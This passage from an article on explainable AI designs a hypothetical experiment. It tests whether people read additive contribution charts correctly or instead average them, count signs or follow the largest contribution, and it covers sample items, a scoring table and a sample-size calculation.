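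Hong and Roth tested only 28 people, and newer language models might imitate people better. But a more capable model could be a worse substitute for human participants, because a good substitute has to make the same mistakes they do. A language model asked to combine four contributions will probably add them, and researchers need to know how many people would average them instead.

Language models could still help check a test before people take it. If a capable model can't answer an item from the explanation, the item may be badly worded or the explanation may lack the answer. But researchers need to test people to estimate how many will get an item wrong.

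### A test for additive explanations

No experiment on AI explanations in this literature was designed to show whether people add contributions, average them, count their signs or follow the largest one. The hypothetical test below illustrates how researchers could find out.

**The model** scores samples of a fictional material. Every sample starts at 100 points, and each of six markers changes the score by a fixed amount if it is present:

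| Bel | Dax | Fen | Kip | Lum | Nor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +40 | +30 | +20 | +5 | +4 | -25 |

The marker names are meaningless, so participants cannot use prior knowledge to guess what the markers do. The model is additive, and participants read this in the instructions.

Both groups practise on the same samples and see the model's score for each. The only difference is that the explanation group also sees a chart of contributions, while the control group sees just the names of the markers that are present. The control group can learn something by comparing scores, so the difference between the groups' results shows what the charts add. Six markers make 64 possible samples. The four items below use 11 of them, which leaves 53 for practice.

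For each item, participants choose which of four samples gets the highest score. For items 1 and 2, everyone sees only the names of the markers, so the explanation group has to apply what they remember to unseen cases. For items 3 and 4, the explanation group also sees charts of the contributions. These items come last so that the charts can't reveal the answers to the earlier items.

| Item | Sample A | Sample B | Sample C | Sample D |
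|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (names only) | Bel, Dax, Nor | Dax | Dax, Fen, Kip, Lum, Nor | Dax, Fen |
| 2 (names only) | Dax, Lum | Bel, Lum, Nor | Fen | Fen, Kip, Lum |
| 3 (with charts) | Dax | Bel, Nor | Dax, Fen | Fen, Kip, Lum |
| 4 (with charts) | Fen, Kip, Lum | Dax, Kip | Bel, Kip, Nor | Dax |

For example, in item 3 the contributions in samples A to D add up to 30, 15, 50 and 29, so the right answer is C. Their averages are 30, 7.5, 25 and 9.7, so someone who averages will choose A. Someone who subtracts the number of negative contributions from the number of positive ones gets 1, 0, 2 and 3, and will choose D. Someone who follows the largest contribution will choose B because of Bel's +40, although Nor cancels most of it.

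The totals are 45, 30, 34 and 50 for item 1; 34, 19, 20 and 29 for item 2; and 29, 35, 20 and 30 for item 4. In item 4, samples B and D differ only by Kip's +5, which raises the total but lowers the average.

**The scoring table** gives the answer each rule leads to. The number in brackets is the loss in value, meaning how many points the chosen sample scores below the best one.

| Item | Adding (correct) | Averaging | Counting signs | Largest contribution |
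|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | B (20) | C (16) | A (5) |
| 2 | A | C (14) | D (5) | B (15) |
| 3 | C | A (20) | D (21) | B (35) |
| 4 | B | D (5) | A (6) | C (15) |

A person who answers B, C, A, D has probably been averaging. But four items are too few to be sure about one person, because someone who guesses has about a one in five chance of matching one of the four rules on at least three items. A real test could use 20 items, as Baer and colleagues did.

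It should also vary them, because people may use rules that are not in the table. Someone who adds only the two largest contributions in each sample would choose A on item 1, just like someone who looks only at the largest. On item 3, the person who adds two would correctly choose C.

Participants give **confidence ratings** after each item, before they see their results. They state the chance that their answer is right, from 25 per cent for a pure guess to 100 per cent for certainty. Researchers can compare these figures directly with accuracy, which they can't do with a rating from 1 to 7. For example, someone whose ratings average 90 per cent but who gets half the items right is overconfident by 40 percentage points.

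A program that adds the contributions shown in the practice charts scores 100 per cent on all four items, so any shortfall in the explanation group comes from reading, memory or arithmetic rather than missing information. The scores that the control group sees are also enough for a program to answer every item, because it can work out the starting value and the six contributions from seven suitably chosen samples.

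Researchers could then replace the invented model with a real one and use SHAP charts. The ceiling might be well below 100 per cent, as it was for SHAP in the furniture experiment by Chen and colleagues. This version would also need a "cannot tell" option and some items for which it is the right answer. In the fever and cough example, one such item would ask what happens to the patient's score without the fever.

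**The number of participants** depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect and how much people vary. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. The standard formula for this kind of calculation is

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.49^2 \times SD^2}{d^2}$$

Here n is the number of people per group, d is the difference to detect and SD is the standard deviation of people's scores. The 2.49 combines the 80 per cent chance of detection with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, in a test for a difference in one direction. Baer and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 17.3 points, which gives 50 people per group.

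The scores in their group with perfect heatmaps varied more than that, with a standard deviation of 23.7 points. If scores in both groups of the new test varied as much, it would need about 94 people per group to detect the same difference. If the control group scored close to chance and its scores varied as little as those of the group with the worst heatmaps, about 60 per group would be enough.

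An average score can also hide a split between good and poor readers, like the one in the group with perfect heatmaps. Researchers who run a test like this should therefore report how many people used each rule, because a group in which half add the features correctly and half average them needs different training from one in which everyone adds carelessly.
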